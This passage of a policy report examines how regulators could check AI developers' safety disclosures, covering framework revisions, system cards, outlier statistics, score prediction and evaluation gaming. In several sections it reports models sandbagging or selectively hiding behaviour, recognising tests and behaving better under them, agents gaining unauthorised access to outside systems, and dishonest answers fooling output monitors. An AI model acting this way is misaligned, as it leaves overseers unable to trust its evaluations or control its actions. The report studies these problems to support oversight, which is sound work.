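| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them. They therefore have no rate, and leaving them out makes the industry look slightly better than it is.

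The rate depends on how finely the researcher divides the text. If a developer mentions a change to its testing rules in one vague sentence and the researcher counts those rules as three commitments, the result is three partly hidden changes instead of one. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent. A language model did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. Most of the disagreement in the model checks was about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one.

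Explanations written as lists left out a slightly smaller share of changes than those written as prose, at 61 per cent against 70 on the strict count, but with eight revisions the difference could be chance. Longer explanations were not clearly better either. Explanations with more separate items tended to leave less out, but the number of items does not fully account for the differences. Microsoft listed six items for 21 changes and OpenAI listed 12 for 42, which is the same ratio, yet Microsoft left out a much larger share.

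### Redlines and weaker commitments

Anthropic has published a redline, a copy of the new document that marks every deletion and addition, for five of its seven revisions, though not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu traced one revision that had a redline, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Anthropic's two written summaries of that revision did not fully identify two of the five.

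A redline shows every change, but it marks a corrected comma the same way as a dropped commitment. Readers still have to find the important changes and judge whether they strengthen or weaken the commitments.

Across all 12 revisions, 306 existing commitments changed materially. In 75 per cent of these cases, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those are included, just under half of all material changes weakened commitments. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75 per cent figure falls to 70 per cent.

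Developers were also less open about changes that weakened a commitment. On the strict count, they did not mention 70 per cent of these, against 52 per cent of changes that strengthened one. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions with an explanation. Zhu suggests that the people who write these explanations may be keen to describe the new measures they worked on, and does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes.

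Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and it gave twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an illustration. The next version referred only to "historical rates", though Google DeepMind described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. In its beta framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. Version 2 kept only a clause leaving third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and its 12-item list of changes omitted this one.

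Existing law does little to prevent such omissions. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The EU Code of Practice calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A general statement about making safeguards "less prescriptive" could satisfy either rule. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

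Structured frameworks would make such a list much easier to check. If every commitment had a permanent number and separate fields for its threshold, the person responsible and the required action, software could compare two versions in seconds and list each changed field. This comparison would have flagged DeepMind's missing "2x", though an official would still have to judge whether "historical rates" was a weaker standard. The regulator should also keep its own dated copy of every framework, because developers replaced nine files without changing the version label or the web address, and two of the replacements contained material changes.

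### Three system cards side by side

Comparisons of system cards rely more on human readers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately. The three researchers then settled disagreements as a group and invited the companies to comment.

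Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to that number for any test. Gemini's report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and Claude's met at most 11 of 23. The report for o3 met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Each company also left out information that a competitor included. For example, all three reported a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave the margin of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for comparison.

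Such gaps can change how a reader understands a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When the researchers added published scores from human experts, the model came out ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test the human experts had faced a harder version, so the comparison there flatters the model.)

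The virology test also shows that a test's answer format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. The test's creators later ran both models on a version that required every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent. A regulator with only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virology laboratory problems.

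Every report failed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The reports are old by AI standards, and developers may have improved since. The researchers chose companies that published more than most, so the average report in spring 2025 was probably worse.

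### Grades from expert readers

Other projects condense much more material into one score for each company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores what developers disclose about their main models, including training data and economic impact as well as risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores only the commitments developers make in their frameworks.

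| | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | Framework scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Basis | 100 points | 37 indicators | 65 criteria |
| Highest | IBM, 95 | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Mistral, F | Cohere, 8% |
| Middle of the range | 40 (mean) | D (mean) | 18% (median) |

People produced all these scores by reading prose, and their methods affect the results. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the criteria changed between editions. The 2025 edition also covered some companies for the first time, including xAI, which tied for last place. Part of the fall may therefore come from harder criteria and the change in companies. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 can't be due to new entrants, though the new criteria may have contributed.

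Scorers also received information in different ways. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the index team compiled reports for the other six. Companies that wrote their own scored above average. They may be more open, or they may know better where to find their own documents. Standard filings would remove that uncertainty because every company would have to answer the same questions itself.

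For the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded the companies on topics in their own fields and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential. An outsider therefore can't recalculate a company's grade or find out which facts would have raised it. The framework study is easier to check because it publishes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores. The safety index also counts whether a company answered the institute's own survey (five of the nine did) and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence for now, so a company could be careful with its models and still lose marks on both.

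The experts agreed with Zhu on one important point, concluding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. This gives Zhu's finding some support, but not fully independent support, since both projects used many of the same documents.

### Safety claims with no second source

In the collection of test results studied by Reuel and colleagues, outside checking appears to be most common for safety. Developers were the only source for 0.8 per cent of results on safety tests, compared with 15.1 per cent on tests of agents. But safety is only one of the 18 categories, and it mainly covers tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, avoid toxic language and resist attempts to get around their safeguards. The collection draws on leaderboards, common testing software and volunteers,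 so it is unlikely to include tests that a developer keeps to itself.

Those private tests matter most when a developer claims that a model is below a dangerous threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons. The report contained no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or difficult planning. Keeping most of the questions secret is sensible, but it means the public can't repeat the test and has to trust Anthropic's score. The Future of Life Institute accepts the same limitation for its whole index, because it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

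Adding fields to the public record would not solve this problem, because the record contains no second result to compare with the developer's. Government AI institutes could supply one, since some developers already share details of their tests with them. A regulator with the power to demand the private questions could give 10 of the 33 to an independent laboratory, have it test the same version of the model with the same settings, and compare the answers with the developer's one by one.

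## Can a regulator find outliers among a dozen developers?

A regulator can tell whether a pump maker's accruals are unusual only by comparing them with those of many other pump makers. An AI regulator would have about a dozen developers to compare, and the most familiar test for outliers barely works in groups that small. Better statistics can help, but a regulator will often learn more by comparing a developer's disclosures with its past disclosures, its other documents or the results of an independent test.

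### Ten refusal rates

A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose ten developers report the share of dangerous requests their models refuse, and the rates are 96, 95, 97, 94, 96, 95, 98, 93, 96 and 40 per cent. The mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 17.6. The last developer is 50 points below the mean, or 2.84 standard deviations, so the rule does not flag it. If its model refused nothing, the distance would still be 2.84 standard deviations.

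This happens because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation it is measured against. If nine developers report the same rate and the tenth reports a rate *d* points lower, the mean falls by *d*/10, which leaves the tenth developer 0.9*d* below it. The standard deviation is *d*/√10, or about 0.316*d*. The tenth developer is therefore about 2.85 standard deviations below the mean, however large *d* is.

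Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) explain in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* that the largest possible distance from the mean among *n* developers is (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations. A three-standard-deviation rule can therefore never flag anyone in a group of ten. With 12 developers the limit is 3.18, so the rule could flag one extreme developer but not two equally extreme ones.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, describe meeting this limit in data on more than 600,000 disk drives in groups of 14. No drive was more than 3.474 standard deviations from its group's mean. That number is 13/√14, the maximum possible in a group of 14, though the team that supplied the data had suspected a physical cause.

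A regulator could lower the cut-off. For ten values, PharmTech gives a cut-off of 2.29 standard deviations at the 5 per cent level, which would catch the developer at 40 per cent. But if the developer at 93 per cent had also reported 40, each would be only 1.90 standard deviations from the mean, and the lower cut-off would miss both. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* recommends this kind of test only for a single outlier in roughly normal data, and refusal rates bunched just below 100 per cent may not be close to normal.

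The leave-one-out method reduces the problem by calculating the mean and standard deviation without one developer, then measuring how far that developer is from the rest. StatPoint's *Outlier Identification* (2005) explains that a strong outlier in a small sample can otherwise distort these figures enough to look ordinary. Without the developer at 40 per cent, the other nine have a mean of 95.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so that developer is nearly 37 standard deviations below their mean.

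The median-based method replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from it. The median of the ten rates is 95.5, and the median distance is 1 point. The developer at 40 per cent is 55.5 points from the median. Multiplying by 0.6745, which puts the result on roughly the same scale as standard deviations, gives a score of 37.4. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a cut-off of 3.5.

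| Method | Cut-off | One developer at 40% | Two developers at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 3 | 2.84 | 1.90 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 36.8 | 2.66 |
| Median-based | 3.5 | 37.4 | 37.4 |

Leave-one-out fails with two outliers because each is still in the data when the software tests the other. Neither outlier changes the median much.

However, the median-based method can be too sensitive when most developers are close together. If the developer at 93 per cent had reported 88 instead, its score would be 5.1, and the regulator would have to investigate a fairly ordinary result. Screening many fields also produces false flags. In simulations with sets of ten ordinary values, Iglewicz and Hoaglin found a false-flag rate of 10 per cent at a cut-off of 3.41. At that rate, a regulator that screened 40 unrelated fields would expect false flags in about four.

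No formula can remove legitimate differences between developers. The one at 40 per cent may have tested its model with disguised requests while the others used direct ones. It may sell to security researchers, who need answers that a public chatbot should refuse. Accounting researchers handle such differences by comparing companies within an industry, but splitting ten developers into two groups of five would lower the largest possible distance from a group's mean to 1.79 standard deviations.

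### Comparisons that need few developers

A regulator can learn a good deal from one developer's record over time. Suppose Heron 2, an earlier model from the imaginary Tarn Labs, refused 480 of 500 dangerous requests, and Heron 3 refuses 455 of the same 500. Chance would rarely produce a fall from 96 to 91 per cent on a test that long. The regulator can ask whether Tarn changed its training, filters or grading without knowing what any competitor reported. But the comparison would not reveal a fault that has been in Tarn's test from the start.

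A developer may also describe the same model in documents for different readers. Suppose Tarn's shares are publicly traded. Its California report says that Heron 3 gives little help to hackers, its EU Model Report reports a score of 58 per cent on a hacking test, and its annual report tells investors the model finds software flaws faster than Tarn's own engineers. All three statements could be true, since finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Still, Tarn has a reason to sound cautious to safety officials and impressive to investors, so reading the documents together makes it harder for Tarn to exaggerate in either direction. The California official would need the EU's AI Office to share the Model Report, which is not public.

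An independent rerun is a stronger check. Tarn reported 96 correct answers out of 150 on the LabFix biology test, or 64 per cent. Suppose an outside laboratory gets 84, or 56 per cent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that repeating a test with identical prompts can move a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using different testing software can move it by more than 5. The laboratory should therefore repeat the test with Tarn's software before anyone accuses Tarn of misreporting. Reuel and colleagues found that conflicts between published scores are common, so a gap alone is weak evidence of misreporting.

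Comparing individual answers requires an estimate of how often two honest runs would disagree. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each run, both runs are right with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². When *p* is 80 per cent, the two runs agree only 68 per cent of the time. Batzner and colleagues used this reasoning to judge that chance could explain the 92 per cent agreement on their test of factual knowledge.

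The researchers also show why the laboratory should match questions by their text. In their product-listing test, the official and repeated results had no questions in common but used the same 1,000 ID numbers. Software that matched questions by number would have reported hundreds of meaningless agreements and disagreements. The researchers avoided this by matching on a digital fingerprint computed from each question and its reference answer.

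A regulator can check incident reports against public accounts. If court filings, news stories and security notices describe three occasions on which Heron 3 agents entered other companies' systems, and Tarn reported only one, the regulator can ask why it did not report the other two. Tarn may have a good legal reason. This method depends on someone outside the company noticing the incident, so it works best for developers that journalists and researchers already watch.

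Declared computing power also has an outside check, which matters because many legal duties begin at 10^26 operations. Suppose that Tarn declares 0.8 × 10^26 for Heron 3. An analyst believes that Tarn used 50,000 chips for 100 days, that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and that the chips achieved 40 per cent of that speed:

```
50,000 × 8,640,000 seconds × 10^15 × 0.40  =  1.7 × 10^26
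```

That would put Heron 3 over the threshold. But if the chips achieved only 20 per cent of their top speed, the estimate falls to 0.86 × 10^26, close to Tarn's figure. The analyst can't settle the matter with this estimate, but the regulator can use it to see that it needs to request the log of how heavily Tarn used its chips.

### Predicting a test score

The accruals model predicts what a company's accruals should be, and a regulator can then examine how far the actual accruals differ from the prediction. The nearest AI equivalent is to predict an AI model's score on one test from its scores on others. This gives the regulator more data points than comparing developers would, because a dozen developers may have released a hundred or more models between them.

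Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability, and each test a difficulty and a slope that shows how quickly scores rise with capability:

```
score  =  1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))
```

Software chooses the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores. The study used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests. Two models can then appear on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

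Suppose Heron 3's other results give it a capability of 2.4, and a biology test has a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2. The formula predicts a score of 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69 per cent. If Tarn reports 45 per cent, the unexplained gap is 24 percentage points. The regulator should leave the biology score out when it estimates Heron 3's capability, for the same reason that it would leave a developer out of the comparison group when judging that developer's refusal rate.

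A single measure of capability doesn't account for specialization. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding test and lower than predicted on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted with images. They regard this as weak evidence that the companies were aiming for different skills. A regulator that treated every gap between predicted and actual scores as suspicious would repeatedly flag companies just because their products differ.

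Zeng and Papailiopoulos allow for some of this in their method, BenchPress. It starts from the average for each test and each model, then adds a correction based on two hidden factors. One roughly tracks general capability, and the other separates kinds of task, such as coding with long documents from competition mathematics. Their data were 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 tests, covering 23 per cent of the possible combinations. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. The median error was 4.8 points for 27 newly released models, when the method had five known scores for each and only older data to learn from.

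Half the predictions missed by more than the median error of 4.6, and a few missed by much more. BenchPress therefore also gives a range that should contain the true score 90 per cent of the time. A regulator that flagged every score outside that range would still flag about one in ten honestly reported scores.

The predictions also share the faults of the public data they are based on. Most of the scores came from AI developers' documents, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that such scores may be too optimistic. If every developer inflated its results by five points, none would stand out. The study kept only tests with results for at least eight models. That rule would exclude a private test of biological weapons skills that one company has run on three models, even though a regulator would care about it far more than about another coding test.

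A regulator could also predict scores from training compute. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, so the regulator could ask why a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor did no better on a test of hacking. This method needs no other test scores, but developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of compute, so the regulator would have to update the curve often. The method also relies on developers declaring their compute honestly.

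### Looking at single answers

Item response theory, which examiners developed for testing people, applies the same idea to individual questions. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Batzner and colleagues fitted it to three sets of results in Every Eval Ever. One set covered 69 models' results on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. They used it to compare how hard the three tests were, but a regulator could use the same data to look for suspicious models, which they did not do.

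The pattern of answers can be suspicious even when the total score is not. A model with an ability of 1 should correctly answer a question of difficulty −2 about 95 per cent of the time, and one of difficulty 3 only 12 per cent of the time. A model that repeatedly fails easy questions and passes hard ones may be failing on purpose.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether patterns in models' answers could reveal which models had been told to hide their normal behavior. They collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety tests. They then told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question, only in the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The answer patterns revealed at least 80 per cent of the cases in which the caution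 was selective.

The test was set to flag 10 per cent of normal models as well. If two models out of 50 were selectively hiding their behavior, a regulator would expect to flag one or two of them and about five of the other 48. The models in the experiment were following a simple instruction, and a model that chose its wrong answers more carefully could be harder to catch.

The test does not work when a model is equally cautious everywhere, because its answers look like those of a model that really is cautious. For that case, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare the model's result on 40 questions with its earlier results. A model that has behaved this way in every test since its release would have no honest result to compare with.

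Their data also suggest a check on refusal rates. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. A developer that reported excellent results on both would be unusual, and an official could ask to see the model's answers. The developer may have found a better way to train models, or it may have trained the model to be cautious only on questions that resemble the test.

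### What a gap can mean

Heron 3 scored 45 per cent on the biology test, 24 points below the predicted 69. The gap could have several causes, and its size doesn't distinguish between them. Tarn may have made a real advance in coding and mathematics but not in biology, which would raise Heron's other scores and therefore the prediction. The coding and mathematics questions may have leaked into Heron's training data, which would raise the prediction without any advance. Or Heron may have deliberately underperformed on the biology test, either on its own or because Tarn trained it to.

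Further tests can separate some of these explanations:

| Cause | New coding and mathematics questions | Pattern of biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real advance in other subjects | Scores stay high | Normal |
| Leaked coding and mathematics tests | Scores fall | Normal |
| Underperformance on some biology questions | Scores stay high | Odd, with failures on easy questions |
| Underperformance on all biology questions | Scores stay high | Normal |

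The top and bottom rows give the same results, and they matter most to a safety regulator because one describes a model that knows little biology and the other a model that is hiding what it knows. Tarn could also have removed dangerous biology from the training data, a sensible precaution that would again produce the same results. To tell these cases apart, the regulator would need Tarn's training records or testers who can draw out abilities that the model does not show at first.

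A score above the prediction is just as ambiguous. Heron may have improved at biology, been trained on the biology questions, or deliberately underperformed on the other tests.

### Car makers' early-warning reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has tried something similar with car makers. Under a law passed in 2000, manufacturers report every quarter on possible defects, giving counts of warranty claims, complaints, property damage claims and dealer reports. They must report every claim or notice of a death or injury individually. NHTSA staff then run statistical tests on the counts to choose which problems to examine.

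Honda failed to report 1,729 death and injury claims between 2003 and 2014, according to the Department of Transportation. It reported 1,114 over the same period (Americus Times-Recorder, *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*), so about 61 per cent of the claims were missing. Eight of the missing cases involved ruptured Takata air bags, a defect that was already the subject of huge recalls (Nawaguna, Fortune, 2015).

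Honda blamed data entry and computer coding errors, according to Automotive Fleet. In its settlement with NHTSA, it also admitted that it had misread the rule on what counts as notice of a death or injury and had wrongly left out some documents from third parties. It paid $70 million, half of it for the missing death and injury reports, and agreed to train its staff and pay for two outside audits.

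NHTSA officials already knew that one car maker reported less than comparable manufacturers, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). The report does not name the company, but the case matches Honda's. Two NHTSA employees called the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omissions in October 2014. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, publicly accused Honda of under-reporting that month, according to WVPE.

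The inspector general found that NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check these reports. The head of the defects office said it relied on the "honor system". Staff asked for the documents behind the figures an average of 23 times a year between 2006 and 2009, but only four times a year between 2010 and 2014, because they had too much other work.

Vague categories made the data worse. Manufacturers had 24 codes for vehicles with more than 15,000 parts, and a fault in an air bag component inside a seat could be filed under air bags, seats or electrical systems. Some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. General Motors filed two similar accounts of a driver's knee knocking the ignition key and shutting off the engine, one under engines and the other under electrical faults. By June 2015, the company's compensation fund had approved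 114 death claims over the ignition switch involved.

A more basic flaw in the statistical analysis was that NHTSA had not worked out what its tests would show if no vehicle had a defect, so its staff could not tell a meaningful outlier from random variation. The staff who interpreted the results told the inspector general that they had no training in statistics. Even a useful ranking did not guarantee action. In a 2011 comparison of 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems, the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the cars with the faulty switch, ranked second for injuries and fourth for fatal incidents, but General Motors did not begin its recall until 2014. Automotive Fleet reported that NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations, the first of which was to find a way to assess and improve the quality of the reports.

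An AI regulator could work out its own baseline before it receives any reports. Suppose each of 12 developers has an average of two independent reportable incidents a year. By chance, a developer would have none in about 14 per cent of years, so one or two of the 12 would usually have nothing to report each year. A blank return would look the same whether the developer had a quiet year or, like Honda, left incidents out, so the regulator would have to inspect the developer's internal records to find out. NHTSA's early-warning team had four people, and a team of that size could assign each person three AI developers to inspect.

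## What misreporting would structured data fail to show?

When software compares filings, it looks for contradictions. An AI developer can give a regulator a false impression without creating any, sometimes without meaning to:

| Problem | Could a comparison of filings reveal it? | What else could? |
|---|---|---|
| A lie that the developer repeats consistently | Only if someone outside the company also files | Test logs, an independent rerun or a whistleblower |
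| A test or incident that the developer leaves out | Sometimes, if an earlier filing or a plan mentioned it | Records of every test run, or the staff who ran them |
| A true score on a weak test | Partly, if the filings record how hard the testers tried | Experts who read the questions, or a better test |
| A true score from a model that behaves differently under test | Rarely, if incident reports conflict with the score | Logs of real use, or research into the model's internal workings |
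| An error that every developer makes | No, because the filings agree | A test that someone builds separately |

### A consistent lie

Heron 3, from the imaginary Tarn Labs, got 96 of the 150 LabFix questions right, or 64 per cent, which is above the threshold of 60 per cent. Suppose Tarn reports 87 correct answers, or 58 per cent, adjusts the confidence interval to match, and records that the model did not reach the threshold. Tarn gives the same figures to California and the EU. The filing passes every validation rule, and 58 per cent is not an unusual score.

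An inspector could detect the lie from Tarn's log of the test. Of the 63 answers that Tarn reported as wrong, nine were right. If the inspector regraded 20 of the 63 at random, she would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one of those nine. Tarn could rewrite the answers before she arrived, so a regulator might require developers to file a digital fingerprint of the log on the day of the test. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches the log if anyone later changes the file. Tarn could still change the answers before computing the code.

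An honest mistake can be just as hard to detect. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers research automation. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model and, in its summary, counted one missing answer as negative. A program would need the individual responses to detect this error. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

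### What a developer leaves out

Suppose Heron 3 could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and that each good test has an 80 per cent chance of showing this. If Tarn runs five such tests and their results are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one fails to show it. Tarn could publish only that result, and every figure in its report would be correct.

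If Tarn had reported all five tests in its older filing, for Heron 2, a comparison would show that four were missing from the newer one. Otherwise, the regulator needs a list of the tests that Tarn planned before it knew the results. Evaluation Cards, the project that lines up public test results from many sources, has a field for a link to such a plan. Reuel and colleagues report that this field was empty for all 635 of their tests.

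Some omissions are accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic had disclosed three of them on 30 July, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August only because it was assembling files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

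Anthropic could have filled in every field of an incident form honestly on 30 July and still reported only three of the four incidents. A field for how many transcripts it searched, and how it chose them, would have helped an official judge how much weight to give that count, but would not have revealed the fourth incident.

A developer can also leave out how close it came to a threshold. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic could therefore have defensibly answered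 "no" in a yes-or-no field for "at least twice as fast". A field for the best estimate and its range would have shown the regulator how close the company was to that threshold.

### What METR saw in the private version

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to non-public material, so its reviews offer a rare test of how much a public report can hide. For a review of Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text.

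In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) was low. Examples in the confidential version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Software that compared Anthropic's public report with other companies' reports could not have found this, because none of those reports contained the relevant facts.

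The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A form with a single field for overall risk would have hidden this disagreement, since both parties would have entered "low". The disagreement matters because the next model may not have the same limits.

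The review describes itself as relatively lightweight and is based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it depended on what the company had chosen to write down. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

METR had much more access for two publications in November. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers could check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. A regulator with a full copy would not have this problem, but the public would still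 have to trust the regulator.

### True scores on weak tests

Suppose Tarn reports that testers tried 100 times to get past Heron 3's safeguards and failed every time. If one attempt in 500 works, there is an 82 per cent chance (0.998^100) that all 100 would fail. A criminal using software to make 5,000 attempts would almost certainly get through.

Comparing filings could help here. If a competitor reported 10,000 attempts, an official would see that Tarn's zero was weaker evidence. But the number of attempts doesn't show how skilled the testers were. Ten thousand clumsy attempts may reveal less than 100 by an expert, so an official would have to read some of them to judge.

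*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important safety claims are often the hardest to check. Researchers can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition test because its data and code are public. But when a developer concludes that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it may publish a summary without the test protocol or the reason for the threshold.

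The paper proposes that researchers list each safety claim they make, along with its scope and the material needed to check it. If nobody outside the company can see that material, even confidentially, the researchers could mention the claim but not use it to argue that a model is below a dangerous threshold. The proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, but a regulator could apply the same rule to filings. Tarn could then keep its test secret from everyone, but the regulator would treat the corresponding field as blank.

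### Models that recognize tests

A developer can run a good test and report it honestly, yet still mislead the regulator if the model behaves better because it detects the test. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when someone was testing it.

In a more recent example, after its test agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and that Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations. It warned that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers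 should consider this result together with the findings on how the model recognizes evaluations. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of such recognition.

The zero may mean that the model has really improved, that it recognizes traps, or both. Suppose Heron 3 oversteps its instructions in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. Tarn gives it 400 test tasks, and it recognizes 360. It oversteps in four of the other 40, so Tarn truthfully reports a rate of 1 per cent, a tenth of the rate in real tasks.

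Separate fields for recognized and unrecognized tasks would solve this if Tarn could tell the two apart. Developers look for passages in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, but a model may recognize a test without writing that down. If such passages become less common, the tests may have become more realistic, or the model may be writing down what it recognizes less often. In its review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly because awareness of being tested might weaken the company's assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

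The better evidence comes from real use. If Tarn reported a rate of zero in tests and then filed several reports of Heron agents breaking into other companies' systems, the regulator would have a contradiction to investigate, but the harm might already have happened. Logs from ordinary work inside the company could show the same contradiction earlier if someone monitors them well.

### Errors that everyone shares

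Agreement between developers' filings is weak evidence of accuracy if they share a source of error. Suppose five developers grade their tests with separate programs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. The chance that all five programs are faulty is 1 in 100,000. If the developers all use the same program, the chance that all five are wrong rises to 1 in 10, and their filings would still agree. A screen for outliers would then flag a sixth developer that used a working program.

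The four incidents at Anthropic, all in evaluations from the same outside partner, show how a fault can spread this way. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. If other developers had used the same setup, each could have filed "isolated from the internet: yes" in good faith. A record of network traffic would have shown the connection at once.

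Graders can share a weakness even when different teams build them. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by Panfilov and others in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every output-based monitor tested. An independent laboratory that reran a developer's test with one of those monitors would confirm the wrong result. The laboratory should therefore sometimes repeat the developer's test exactly, to check the reported number, and sometimes use a different method, to check whether the number measures what the developer thinks it does.

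### Writing for the machine

Companies change their reports when they know that software will read them. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang used the SEC's download records to estimate how many of the readers of a company's filings were programs. They counted an address as a machine if it downloaded many companies' filings in a day. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process, for example by separating tables clearly from text.

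Companies with many machine readers also changed their tone. In 2011, two finance researchers published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and investors began to use it in their programs. These companies then cut back on the words on that list, compared with words that only an older, general-purpose list counted as negative. Better news does not easily explain this, because it should have reduced both kinds of word.

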